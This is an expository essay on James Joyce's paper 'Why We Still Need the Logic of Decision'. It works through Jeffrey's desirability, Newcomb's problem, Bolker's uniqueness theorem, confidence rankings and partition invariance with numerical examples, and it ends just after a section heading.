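# James Joyce's "Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision": Jeffrey's theory as the common basis of evidential and causal decision theory

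## Jeffrey's theory, the two charges against it, and Joyce's defence

Decision theory studies how a person ought to choose when she is unsure what will result. Most versions rest on expected utility, which is the average of how good an act's possible outcomes would be, weighted by how likely each one is. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defined an act's expected utility as, roughly, how good the news would be that one is going to perform it. His rule, which philosophers now call evidential decision theory, is to choose the act whose performance would be the best news. The rule of its main rival, causal decision theory, is to choose the act that one can expect to bring about the best results.

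James M. Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, is a causal decision theorist, but in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) defends most of what Jeffrey wrote. He thinks Jeffrey was wrong about which acts to choose but right about what it takes to have rational beliefs and desires. He also makes the stronger claim that causal decision theorists cannot properly state their own theory without Jeffrey's account of desire.

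Joyce wrote the paper for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour at the 1998 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, which partly explains its tone. Ethan Bolker, the mathematician whose theorems underpin Jeffrey's system, dates the symposium to 24 October in his talk notes *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998). The journal *Philosophy of Science* published Joyce's thirteen dense pages in September 2000, alongside papers by Bolker and the philosopher Richard Bradley. Joyce condenses, and in places extends, parts of his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, and refers readers to it for most of the proofs.

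### Desirability as news value

In the older theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, states of the world, acts and outcomes are different kinds of thing. An act is a function from states to outcomes, and the agent has probabilities for states but not for acts. Jeffrey treated all three as propositions, such as "It will be sunny tomorrow" (a state), "I study tonight" (an act) and "I pass the exam" (an outcome). An agent can have a degree of belief in each proposition and a desire about it. Acts are the propositions she can make true if she chooses.

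The desirability of a proposition X, written des(X), measures how welcome the news would be that X is true. Take a set of possible worlds w, each detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about. Then

des(X) = Σ prob(w given X) × des(w)

where the sum runs over all the worlds. Joyce calls this the Jeffrey/Bolker equation. To find out how good the news of X would be, the agent supposes she has learned X, asks how likely each world now is, and averages the desirabilities of the worlds with those weights.

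A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, has a convenient example. A student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying costs her an evening's fun. Suppose also that she gives even odds to her studying at all. Her four possible worlds then look like this:

| World | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Studies and passes | 0.45 | 1 |
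| Studies and fails | 0.05 | −8 |
| Doesn't study and passes | 0.10 | 5 |
| Doesn't study and fails | 0.40 | −2 |

The desirability of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Jeffrey's rule is to choose the act with the highest desirability, so she should study. The same equation gives a value to things she can't simply choose. The desirability of passing is (0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 5) / 0.55, or about 1.7, and that of failing is about −2.7.

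News values can be surprising, because a piece of news also changes the probability of other things. Jeffrey's example, in the chapter *Decision*, is "death before dishonour". Someone means to kill himself if he is dishonoured today. He assigns probability 0.33 and desirability 0 to being dishonoured and dead tomorrow, 0.33 and 1 to being dead with his honour intact, 0.01 and −100 to living on dishonoured, and 0.33 and 10 to living on with honour. News of his death then has desirability 0.5 and news of his dishonour −2.9, so he prefers death. Yet he also prefers "I am not dead", at 6.8, to "I am not dishonoured", at 5.5. Learning that he will be alive tomorrow makes it very unlikely that he was dishonoured, since he would almost certainly have killed himself, whereas learning that his honour is safe leaves an even chance that he will be dead.

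### Newcomb's problem

Nobody objects to Jeffrey's rule in the exam case, where studying is a sign of passing because it helps students pass. The objections concern cases where an act is a sign of an outcome but doesn't help to cause it. The standard example is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into decision theory in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

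An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is right 90% of the time, whichever way people choose. The agent knows all this and cares only about money.

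| | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works out the evidential values with a predictor of this accuracy:

des(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

des(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

So by Jeffrey's rule she should take one box. The value of taking one box exceeds that of taking both by a million times the difference her choice makes to her confidence that the million is there, minus a thousand. As Jeffrey pointed out, taking one box therefore has the higher value whenever that difference is above 0.001. The predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

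But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and in either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The textbook chapter describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants to help. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both. One-boxers reply that they are the ones who end up rich. Two-boxers answer that the people who won a million were lucky in the boxes they faced, and that even they could have had $1,000 more by taking both.

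Realistic cases can have the same structure. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop cancer, so that smoking is a sign of the danger but doesn't add to it. The same chapter gives a numerical example of such a case. Smoking adds 1 to utility, cancer subtracts 10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking. The desirability of smoking is then −7 and that of abstaining is −2. By Jeffrey's rule, a person who accepted the hypothesis should give up smoking, even though she enjoys it and believes it does her no harm.

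Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed a proposal that Robert Stalnaker had made in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. They asked what would happen if the agent performed each act, and weighted each world by the probability that it would result:

U(A) = Σ prob(if A were done, w would result) × des(w)

Her choice cannot change the prediction, so these probabilities are the same whichever act she chooses. If she gives a 50% chance to his having predicted one box, taking one box comes to 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000, and taking both comes to 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. Any other probability also leaves both boxes ahead by exactly 1,000. This formula uses the same values of the worlds, des(w), as Jeffrey's but weights them differently, and much of Joyce's later argument depends on that.

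### What Joyce gives up and what he keeps

Joyce sets out to answer two charges against Jeffrey's theory. The first, which comes from Newcomb's problem, is that Jeffrey's rule confuses signs of good results with causes of them. The second is about measuring beliefs and desires, which decision theorists usually hope to infer from a person's preferences. In most theories, a rich enough set of preferences fixes a single set of probabilities. Bolker proved that this generally isn't so in Jeffrey's theory, so the strength of a person's beliefs remains partly indeterminate even when all her preferences are known.

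Joyce's defence depends on separating two parts of Jeffrey's theory. He describes an agent by her preference ranking, which orders propositions by which she would rather learn to be true, and her confidence ranking, which orders them by how confident she is in them. What he calls the theory of pure rationality covers which rankings she can rationally hold, while the theory of choice covers which acts she can rationally choose given those rankings. Jeffrey conflated the two theories by using des for both.

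Newcomb's problem is a counterexample to Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts but not to his account of desire, which is the part Joyce wants to keep. A committed two-boxer can agree that she would be delighted to learn that she is about to take one box, since this would mean that the million is very probably there. The figures 900,000 and 101,000 correctly describe which news she would prefer, but she denies that she should choose by them.

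Joyce argues for three conclusions:

- The failure to fix unique probabilities is less serious than it looks. Rival theories avoid it only through implausible assumptions about people's preferences, and anyone who wants unique probabilities can have them in Jeffrey's theory by placing separate constraints on beliefs.
- A theory meant for choices that people actually face must give an act the same expected utility however one divides up the possibilities. Joyce calls this partition invariance. Jeffrey's equation has it, and the usual formulas of causal decision theory do not.
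- Jeffrey's theory is not viable as a logic of decision, but every reasonable decision theory, the causal kind included, must incorporate its account of rational belief and desire.

Joyce asserts "without argument" that any reasonable rule of choice must take account of what the agent thinks her acts will cause, and that nobody can reduce these causal beliefs to ordinary conditional probabilities, such as the probability of cancer given smoking. This matters a great deal to his quarrel with Jeffrey, who spent years trying to show the opposite. The rest of the paper depends on it less, because Joyce's case that the causal theory needs Jeffrey's account of desire would survive even if someone found a reduction.

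### Jeffrey's attempts to do without causes

Jeffrey long accepted that taking both boxes was correct, and looked for a way to reach that answer without putting causal notions into the theory. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) he proposed that a rational choice must be ratifiable, meaning that it must still look best by the probabilities the agent would have once she had finally decided on it. If she settles on one box, she is 90% sure the million is there. Switching to both boxes would then have an expected payoff of 901,000 against 900,000, so she cannot ratify her decision. If she settles on both boxes, the million is only 10% likely, and taking both still has the higher expected payoff, 101,000 against 100,000, so she can ratify that decision.

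That gives the causal theorist's answer, but the calculation holds the contents of the box fixed while the act varies. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argues that one cannot define ratifiability precisely without first picking out states that the agent cannot influence, which takes causal judgment. Someone who has already made that judgment might as well apply the causal rule directly. Also, in some problems no act is ratifiable. In Skyrms's "mean demon" case, a demon foresees which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges for that act to bring a loss, 50 for one act or 100 for the other, while the act she rejects would have brought no loss. Whichever act she chooses, she then wishes she had chosen the other. Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability fails in some cases.

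He had tried a related idea in 1981. He thought that by the end of deliberation an agent knows her own beliefs and desires so well that her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so the evidential and causal rules agree. Huttegger explains how Skyrms undermined this with a model in which the agent drifts towards whichever act currently looks better, and the evidence her act provides fades as she nears certainty. An agent who starts out undecided drifts towards taking one box, but the evidential advantage of doing so shrinks until the two acts tie, and she gets stuck there, still undecided. Huttegger offers other models of deliberation in which she ends up taking both boxes, but he allows that the two theories can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her decisions.

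In the end Jeffrey changed his mind about Newcomb's problem itself. In 1983 he remarked that one might see it as a rock on which Bayesianism must founder, but in 2004 he no longer counted it as a genuine decision problem (Slezak 2005, *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*). His 2004 book, *Subjective Probability*, was his last (Fitelson 2005, in a review of the book).

The argument appears in *Decision*. When someone really is deciding, the probability that she will perform a given act must be free to change, since it ends near 1 for whichever act she picks. Regarding the act as a cause means keeping the probability of the effect given the act constant while the probability of the act itself changes. Newcomb problems don't allow this, because they specify both how likely each prediction is given each act and how likely each act is given each prediction, and together these numbers fix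 the probability of the act. If the predictor's 90% holds in both directions, for instance, the agent's probability of taking both boxes must be exactly 1/2. She then cannot decide what to do, and can only discover what something else has decided for her. Jeffrey compared such problems to M. C. Escher's endless staircase, where every step makes sense but the whole does not.

The central claim of Joyce's 2007 reply, which he called the evidential autonomy thesis, is that a deliberating agent may ignore whatever evidence she has about what she is likely to do (quoted in Liu and Price, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, 2019). She may do so because beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. If her growing confidence that she will take both boxes helps make her do so, that confidence supplies its own evidence, which can outweigh any record of how people like her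 have chosen. Jeffrey's arithmetic requires even odds only as her starting point. She can rationally move away from them, so she does face a decision, and the counterexample to Jeffrey's rule stands.

The thesis has support beyond Joyce's own work. Isaac Levi held, against Joyce, that a deliberating agent can have no probabilities for her own acts. Liu and Price argue that this dispute is largely about words, because Joyce counts as a kind of belief what others would call an intention, and that both sides accept that an agent does not settle what to do by predicting it from the evidence. But Joyce limits the thesis to acts that the agent sees as depending entirely on her present decision, such as reaching for a box. Giving up cigarettes often isn't such an act. Jeffrey's description may well be right for his best case, the smoker who has "quit" many times already and believes that her genes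 set the odds on her doing so again.

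## Whether an agent's preferences reveal her beliefs

The second charge against Jeffrey is that preferences don't fix a single set of probabilities in his theory. This matters most to a project shared by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, the statistician Bruno de Finetti and Savage. They hoped to explain why rational beliefs obey the laws of probability by showing that anyone with orderly preferences must have beliefs that do. The project fails within Jeffrey's theory, but Joyce thinks this counts against the project rather than the theory.

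To explain why, he divides Jeffrey's account of pure rationality into three requirements:

- **Axiology** concerns preferences alone. At least one pair of functions, a probability and a desirability, must satisfy the Jeffrey/Bolker equation and put propositions in the agent's order of preference.
- **Epistemology** concerns confidence alone. At least one probability function must put propositions in her order of confidence.
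- **Coherence** connects the two rankings. If X is likelier than Y according to every probability function that could figure in an account of her preferences, she must be more confident of X than of Y.

An observer who knew all of an agent's preferences and nothing else about her could work out the comparisons of confidence that Coherence forces on her. Joyce calls these her manifest confidence ranking. Two theorems of Bolker's determine how much this ranking leaves out.

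### What Bolker proved

Bolker's existence theorem gives conditions on preferences that are enough to satisfy Axiology. Broome's (1990) *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* sets them out for economists. The ranking must be complete, transitive and in a certain sense continuous, and it must meet two further conditions. One, called averaging, requires that if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies between them in her ranking. For example, news that she has won either a car or a bicycle is worse than news of the car and better than news of the bicycle.

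The other condition, impartiality, allows comparisons of probability. Suppose X and Y are incompatible and equally welcome, and Z is incompatible with both and more welcome than either. "X or Z" is then worse news than Z, and the likelier X is, the worse it is. So if "X or Z" and "Y or Z" are equally welcome, X and Y must be equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result for every choice of Z, whether more or less welcome than X and Y. Broome complains that the condition only makes sense to someone who already thinks in terms of expected utility, though he finds the same fault in Savage's corresponding postulate. Bolker himself compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

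For simplicity, Joyce writes the Jeffrey/Bolker equation as a sum over single worlds, but the theorem needs a set of propositions with no smallest members, so that one can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. In Broome's example, a refreshing swim with friends divides into swims with and without cramp, and swims with cramp divide into those where the swimmer drowns and those where she doesn't. So no proposition is a final outcome whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs.

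Bolker's uniqueness theorem, which Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restated for Jeffrey's theory, specifies how much the preferences leave open. Set the desirability of a tautology at 0, since it is no news at all, and that of some welcome proposition at 1. If prob and des fit the agent's preferences, then so do

prob_c(X) = prob(X) × (1 + c × des(X))

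des_c(X) = des(X) × (1 + c) / (1 + c × des(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c × des(X) positive for every X. Every other pair that fits, on the same scale, comes from these equations.

Take an agent with three worlds to consider. (Strictly, each "world" here is a region that she could divide further, every part of it being as welcome as the whole.) With c = 0.5, the equations give:

| World | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
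|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −3 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |

All her preferences stay the same, because des_c always rises when des rises. For instance, "worst or middle" goes from −0.33 to −0.6, which is still between the worst world and the middle one. On the new numbers, she thinks the worst world half as likely and dreads it three times as much. In each row, probability times desirability is 1.5 times what it was, and her preferences don't show how that product divides into belief and desire.

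Here c can be anything between −1 and 1. The middle world has probability 0.5 whatever c is, while the worst can have any probability between 0 and 0.5, and the best has the remainder. So her preferences show that she considers the middle world likelier than the worst, but not how she compares the worst with the best, since c = −0.5 would give the worst 0.375 and the best 0.125.

Briggs (2014) gives an everyday example in *Lecture 3*. Someone hears a noise at the door and hopes it is the mail carrier, who may bring a bill or a friend's letter, rather than a visitor, who may be a bill collector or the friend. She may think the collector is likelier than the friend, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and value their visits at −8 and 10. Or she may think the friend is likelier, with probabilities of 0.3 for the friend and 0.18 for the collector, but dread the collector more, valuing his visit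 at −14 and the friend's at 7. With suitable probabilities and values for the bill and the letter, her preferences are the same in both cases.

The limits on c depend on how high and how low desirabilities can go. If they have no upper bound, a negative c would make some of the new probabilities negative, and if they have no lower bound, a positive c would. Only when desirabilities are unbounded in both directions must c be 0, which makes the probabilities unique. Joyce thinks a rational agent would never have such preferences, because of the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble's prizes double each time their probability halves and its expected value is infinite. Broome doubts that the paradox applies here, because constructing the gamble requires attaching chosen probabilities to the prizes, whereas in Jeffrey's theory propositions keep the probabilities the agent actually gives them.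 But Broome also admits that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey managed to explain intuitively what makes preferences unbounded. In any case, it would be strange if a person needed unbounded desirabilities to have definite beliefs.

### Beliefs that preferences leave open

Joyce's Result 1 is that an agent with bounded preferences can satisfy Axiology and Coherence even though her beliefs break the laws of probability. The agent with three worlds might be more confident that the best world is actual than that the worst is, and also more confident that the best is *not* actual than that the worst is not. No probability function allows both, because the more probable of two propositions always has the less probable negation. But her manifest confidence ranking leaves both comparisons open, so neither opinion conflicts with it. Joyce concludes that the laws of probability are an independent requirement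 on belief, which one cannot derive from requirements on preference.

To save the derivation, one could add a principle Joyce calls Manifestation, on which a rational agent holds only the comparative beliefs that her preferences force on her. The agent would then have no view on whether the best world is more likely than the worst, so she couldn't have an incoherent one. Joyce regards Manifestation as a relic of behaviourism, but his main objection is that it makes the ability to hold beliefs depend on the strength of desires. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely and treat some things as evidence for others.

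The three-world example supports him. Suppose the agent comes to recognise two further possibilities, both extremely and equally improbable, worth 10 and −10. Now c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which confines the probability of the world worth −1 to roughly 0.225 to 0.275. Under Manifestation, she could now think that world less likely than some proposition with a probability of 0.3, which she couldn't before. But recognising two such improbable possibilities shouldn't change which opinions she can hold.

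Eriksson and Hájek later used a similar figure, a Zen monk who is indifferent among all things, to argue against every theory that ties belief conceptually to preference. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, agrees that a person's actual preferences don't always determine her beliefs. He adds that the monk isn't needed to show this, because people with ordinary desires can also have all the same preferences but different beliefs. But he doubts that many defenders of these theories ever thought actual preferences always determine beliefs. On his reading, Ramsey thought that beliefs cause preferences and never identified the two.

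Elliott himself proposes distinguishing beliefs by the preferences they *would* produce in combination with different desires. He imagines a robot with separate compartments for beliefs and desires. Suppose an investigator can't tell what the robot believes from its present preferences. She could hold the belief compartment fixed, vary the desires, and record the resulting preferences, and different beliefs would give different records.

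The idea works for the agent with three worlds. Suppose her tastes changed but her beliefs did not, so that she now valued the worlds she used to rank worst and best at 1 and the middle one at −1. If she gives the old worst and best worlds a probability of 0.25 each, she will be indifferent between "worst or middle" and "best or middle", since each is worth −0.33. If she gives the worst 0.125 and the best 0.375, she will prefer "best or middle", which is worth −0.14, to "worst or middle", which is worth −0.6.

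This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the monk example refutes all preference-based accounts of belief. It doesn't defend Manifestation, which is about the preferences a person actually has. Nor does it explain why beliefs should obey the laws of probability, because Elliott assumes that the agent forms her preferences by something like expected utility.

### How other theories get unique probabilities

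A critic could instead blame Jeffrey's theory, since Savage and others do derive a single probability function from preferences. Joyce calls their method "mostly smoke and mirrors". For any two events X and Y, it requires prospects A and B such that A with X is exactly as good as B with Y, and A without X is exactly as good as B without Y. Suppose X is a flood that destroys the agent's town and Y is her winning the lottery. It is hard to think of a prospect that would be as good for her in the flood as some other would be if she won. Savage ensures that such pairs exist by assuming "constant acts", which produce an equally desirable outcome in every circumstance.

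Broome makes the related point that Savage's agent must have preferences among all assignments of outcomes to states, including one where a coin landing heads causes fine weather tomorrow, which no coin toss could do. In Jeffrey's theory she keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, and Jeffrey considered this the theory's main advantage.

Even with all these prospects, Savage's derivation secures uniqueness only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, as *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out. Without that assumption, someone who is indifferent between $100 if it rains and $100 if it stays dry may think the two equally likely, or she may think dry weather three times as likely and value money three times as much in the rain. Belief and desire trade off here much as they do in Bolker's equations, so I don't think Savage's theorem counts much against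 Jeffrey's theory. Joyce's other reason for not adopting Savage's theory is that its expected utilities depend on how one chooses the states.

In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), Richard Bradley gets unique probabilities while keeping most of Jeffrey's framework by adding conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, the trip is off", to the things an agent can have preferences about. Such a prospect resembles a bet. By his formula, the value of "if the worst world isn't actual, the best is" is the desirability of the best world times the probability that the worst isn't actual, plus the desirability of the worst times its probability. For the three-world agent, this is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5 on the original numbers and 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × (−3) = 0.5 on the new ones.

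We can compare the conditional with the news that either the best world is actual or a certain half of the middle region is. This disjunction is worth 0.5 on the original numbers and 0.6 on the new ones, so an agent with the original beliefs is indifferent between it and the conditional, while an agent with the new beliefs prefers the disjunction. Preferences about conditionals therefore distinguish two states of mind that preferences about Jeffrey's propositions could not.

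Joyce objected to a 1999 version of Bradley's theorem because it assumed that for any X and Y there is some Z that would make "Y and Z" exactly as welcome as X. In the 2006 paper Bradley relies on much the same assumption, which he calls mitigation and concedes is strong. He says that it only makes the proof easier and doesn't affect the result. The example of the three-world agent gives this claim some support. She violates mitigation, because no part of her worst world is as good as her best world, but the conditional still distinguished her beliefs.

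Bradley's route has another drawback, however. He sets the probability of a conditional equal to the probability of its second part given its first. David Lewis and others proved that this is generally impossible if conditionals are ordinary propositions, so Bradley has to give them a logic of their own. A philosopher who thinks that conditionals are ordinary propositions will not accept his route, whatever she thinks of mitigation.

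### Adding a confidence ranking

Joyce's own solution is to put conditions directly on confidence. He starts with de Finetti's axioms. The agent can compare any two propositions, her comparisons are transitive, she is more confident of a tautology than of a contradiction, and adding the same alternative to two propositions, when it is incompatible with both, never changes which is likelier. The mathematician Villegas added a continuity condition: if "X₁ or X₂ or … or Xₙ" is not likelier than Y for any n, then neither is the infinite disjunction. He proved that exactly one probability function fits her ranking if these conditions hold and every proposition in which she has any confidence divides into parts in which she has less. Roughly, one can cut the tautology into ever smaller, equally likely pieces and count how many it takes to match the likelihood of a given proposition.

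Two further conditions link confidence to preference. Impartiality* extends Bolker's test to propositions that may differ in value. Suppose Z is worth 10 and has probability 0.2, while X and Y are worth 0 and have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. "X or Z" is then worth 0.2 × 10 / 0.5 = 4, and "Y or Z" is worth 0.2 × 10 / 0.3, or about 6.7. Adding X to Z lowers the value more than adding Y does, so an agent with these preferences must be more confident of X. If X and Y differ in value, the test applies only when the one closer in value to Z changes the value at least as much as the other does. Otherwise, a large change might just mean that the proposition is very bad or very good.

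Under Nullity* as printed, the agent must treat X as having no chance of being true exactly when there is some Y that she ranks equally with "Y or X" but not with X. The idea is that if X is better or worse news than Y, and adding X to Y makes no difference, then she must be giving X no weight. But the condition needs Y to be incompatible with X. Otherwise Y could be a tautology, which would make "Y or X" a tautology too, and any X that she doesn't rank equally with the tautology would count as impossible. This is easy to fix, and the fix doesn't harm Joyce's argument.

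Result 2 is that if her preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms, her confidence ranking satisfies those of de Finetti and Villegas, and the two linking conditions hold, then a single probability function represents her confidence and also combines with a desirability function to represent her preferences. The lemma behind it shows how confidence removes the freedom that Bolker found. Start from any pair prob₀ and des₀ that fits her preferences, and let prob be the probability that fits her confidence. For any X with positive probability and desirability,

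c = (prob(X) − prob₀(X)) / (prob₀(X) × des₀(X))

Suppose we start with the original numbers for the three worlds, and her confidence ranking gives the best world a probability of 0.375. Then c = (0.375 − 0.25) / (0.25 × 1) = 0.5. This value determines all the others, so the worst world must have probability 0.125 and desirability −3.

### A solution or a concession

With Result 2, Joyce concedes that preference isn't basic. The axioms on confidence fix the agent's probabilities without reference to her preferences, which then only have to fit those probabilities. He concedes this gladly, since he had already argued that beliefs are subject to their own standards.

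Joyce may have replaced one implausibly rich ranking with another, since nobody has compared every pair of propositions or divided them endlessly into finer ones. In a footnote he says that a modest theory should require only that a person's confidence ranking be *extendible* to one that meets the axioms. This is much more believable, but different extensions may yield different probabilities, so uniqueness is lost again. His solution is therefore for those who insist on uniqueness, which he does not think rationality demands. It still assumes less than Savage's, because the agent needs opinions only about propositions she already understands and never has to consider causally impossible gambles.

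Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue against a more general assumption, that we can use representation theorems to explain what beliefs are or why they should be probabilistic. Suppose Sherlock Holmes acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but kept his own preferences. A theorem that derives probabilities from preferences would assign him the same probabilities as before, even though his beliefs had changed. They argue that we can describe someone as an expected utility maximiser even if she isn't one, just as we can describe a cash machine as a tireless bank teller. Showing that only one such description fits her preferences doesn't help, since that description could still be false.

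This objection damages Savage's project more than Joyce's. In Result 2 the probability function has to match the agent's own confidence ranking, so it can't differ from her beliefs as it does in the Holmes case. The theorem gives Joyce an exact account of when a set of beliefs and a set of desires belong together. He doesn't use it to justify the laws of probability, which he assumes as premises.

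Preferences may still contribute more than that. In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott considers two people, one who gives three states probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and another who gives them 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. Both rank every proposition in the same order of confidence. But the first is indifferent between gaining one unit of utility in the second state and gaining two in the third, while the second person would need to gain three in the third state to be indifferent. Elliott uses Savage's large set of acts, to which Joyce would object, and claims only that such cases are possible. They don't contradict Result 2, because three states can't be divided indefinitely. But real people's confidence rankings are coarse too, so their preferences could settle how much more likely one thing seems to them than another when their confidence rankings alone do not.

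## Why expected utility must not depend on how the possibilities are divided

In Savage's theory, an act's expected utility depends on how the states are chosen. Joyce considers this a stronger reason to keep Jeffrey's theory than any reason to do with measuring beliefs. A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true, such as "I pass" and "I fail". An agent can describe the same decision with many partitions, and a theory is partition invariant if it gives the same expected utility whichever one she uses.

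Jeffrey's theory has this property. For any proposition X and any partition,

des(X) = Σ prob(E given X) × des(X and E)

where the sum runs over the members E of the partition. Take the student with the exam. Before she learns anything, her prospects are worth −0.25, the average over her four worlds. She gets the same figure if she divides the possibilities by whether she studies, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.6), or by whether she passes, 0.55 × 1.73 + 0.45 × (−2.67).

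How the agent groups the worlds makes no difference because des(X and E) is already an average over the worlds where X and E are both true. For any world w in E, prob(E given X) × prob(w given X and E) equals prob(w given X), so every world keeps the weight it had in the Jeffrey/Bolker equation.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage's formula is

U(A) = Σ prob(S) × u(A and S)

where u(A and S) is the utility of the outcome that act A has in state S. Joyce points out that this is sure to be correct only for "grand world" decisions, in which the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about. The decisions people actually face are "small world" ones, whose outcomes leave a great deal open.

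Suppose someone is deciding whether to go swimming and considers only whether the day will be warm. The outcome "a swim on a warm day" leaves open whether she gets cramp. If she gives cramp a probability of 0.1 when swimming on a warm day, and values the swim at −20 with cramp and 10 without it, the outcome's desirability in Jeffrey's theory is 7. The expected utility she calculates for swimming is the same whether she uses 7 or lists cramp separately. In Savage's theory, the utilities of outcomes don't depend on the agent's beliefs, so to rely on his formula she has to keep dividing outcomes until they leave open nothing she cares about.

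Nobody ever finishes doing that, which is why Joyce says that partition invariance is "not an optional virtue". A rule that is reliable only for grand worlds can't be relied on for any decision a person will ever make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if different partitions favour different acts, an act can't be rational just because it has the highest expected utility on some accurate description of the problem, since too many acts would qualify.

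However, invariance doesn't prevent the mistakes that come from considering the possibilities too coarsely. It guarantees that 7 is the right figure to use if the agent's opinions about cramp average out at 7, but someone who has never thought about cramp may use 10 instead.

Jeffrey's framework at least lets her make the correction without starting again. For this reason, London and Mohseni (2025) chose it in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* to model people who are still working out what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they divide "split the orange" into more specific propositions and find that one wants only the seeds and the other only the rind.

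### Two descriptions of Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, Savage's formula can recommend either act, depending on how the states are divided. If the agent uses the states "the predictor predicted one box" and "the predictor predicted both", the formula agrees with Gibbard and Harper's rule, and taking both boxes has an expected utility 1,000 higher than taking one.

But she could equally well divide the possibilities by whether the prediction is right:

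| | Prediction right (0.9) | Prediction wrong (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | 900,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | 101,000 |

Taking one box now has a much higher expected utility, although the table contains the same four payoffs and every entry is accurate. The problem is that her choice affects whether his prediction was right, even though it can't affect what he predicted.

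The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that evidential and causal decision theorists can accept the same formula but disagree about which states to use in it. Evidential theorists require states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal theorists require states that are causally independent of them. "The prediction is right" meets the evidential requirement because it has a probability of 0.9 whichever act she performs, while "He predicted one box" meets the causal requirement.

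An even worse choice of states is possible. Lewis observed that if all the worlds within each state are equally good, u(A and S) is just the value of S, so every act gets the same expected utility. An agent who used the states "things turn out well" and "things turn out badly" would therefore be indifferent among all her acts.

### Why changing the probabilities isn't enough

Gibbard and Harper's rule handles the table above because it uses the probability that each state *would* hold if the agent performed the act. If she took both boxes, the prediction would be right only if he had predicted both, which she thinks is 50% likely. Taking both therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000, and taking one has an expected utility of 500,000.

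She still needs a value for each combination of act and state. When the states are single worlds there is no difficulty, because des(w) is available. For anything coarser, the obvious candidate is Jeffrey's desirability:

U(A) = Σ prob(if A were done, E would hold) × des(A and E)

If she instead uses the coarsest partition, its only member is a tautology. The tautology would be true whatever she did, so its probability is 1, and "A and the tautology" is equivalent to A. The formula therefore reduces to U(A) = des(A), which is 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. A causal decision theorist who leaves the possibilities undivided thus evaluates acts just as an evidential one does.

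Lewis's remedy was to restrict the partitions. He admitted only dependency hypotheses, which are maximally specific propositions about how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. His formula is

U(A) = Σ prob(K) × des(A and K)

where K runs over these hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem there are two of them. According to one, she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both, and according to the other she would get nothing or $1,000. "The prediction is right" is not a dependency hypothesis, so the troublesome table can't arise.

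Lewis's values for "A and K" are Jeffrey's. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Lewis starts with values for worlds and extends them to all other propositions by averaging, exactly as the Jeffrey/Bolker equation does. This is good evidence for Joyce's view that causal theorists rely on Jeffrey's account of desire, whether or not they say so. But Lewis's overall formula still works only for approved partitions. Joyce acknowledges that some causal theorists accept this restriction. It means that an agent who wants to be sure of her answer must first set out her problem in terms of complete causal hypotheses, which few people could do for a decision about their career or health.

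### Imaging and Joyce's formula

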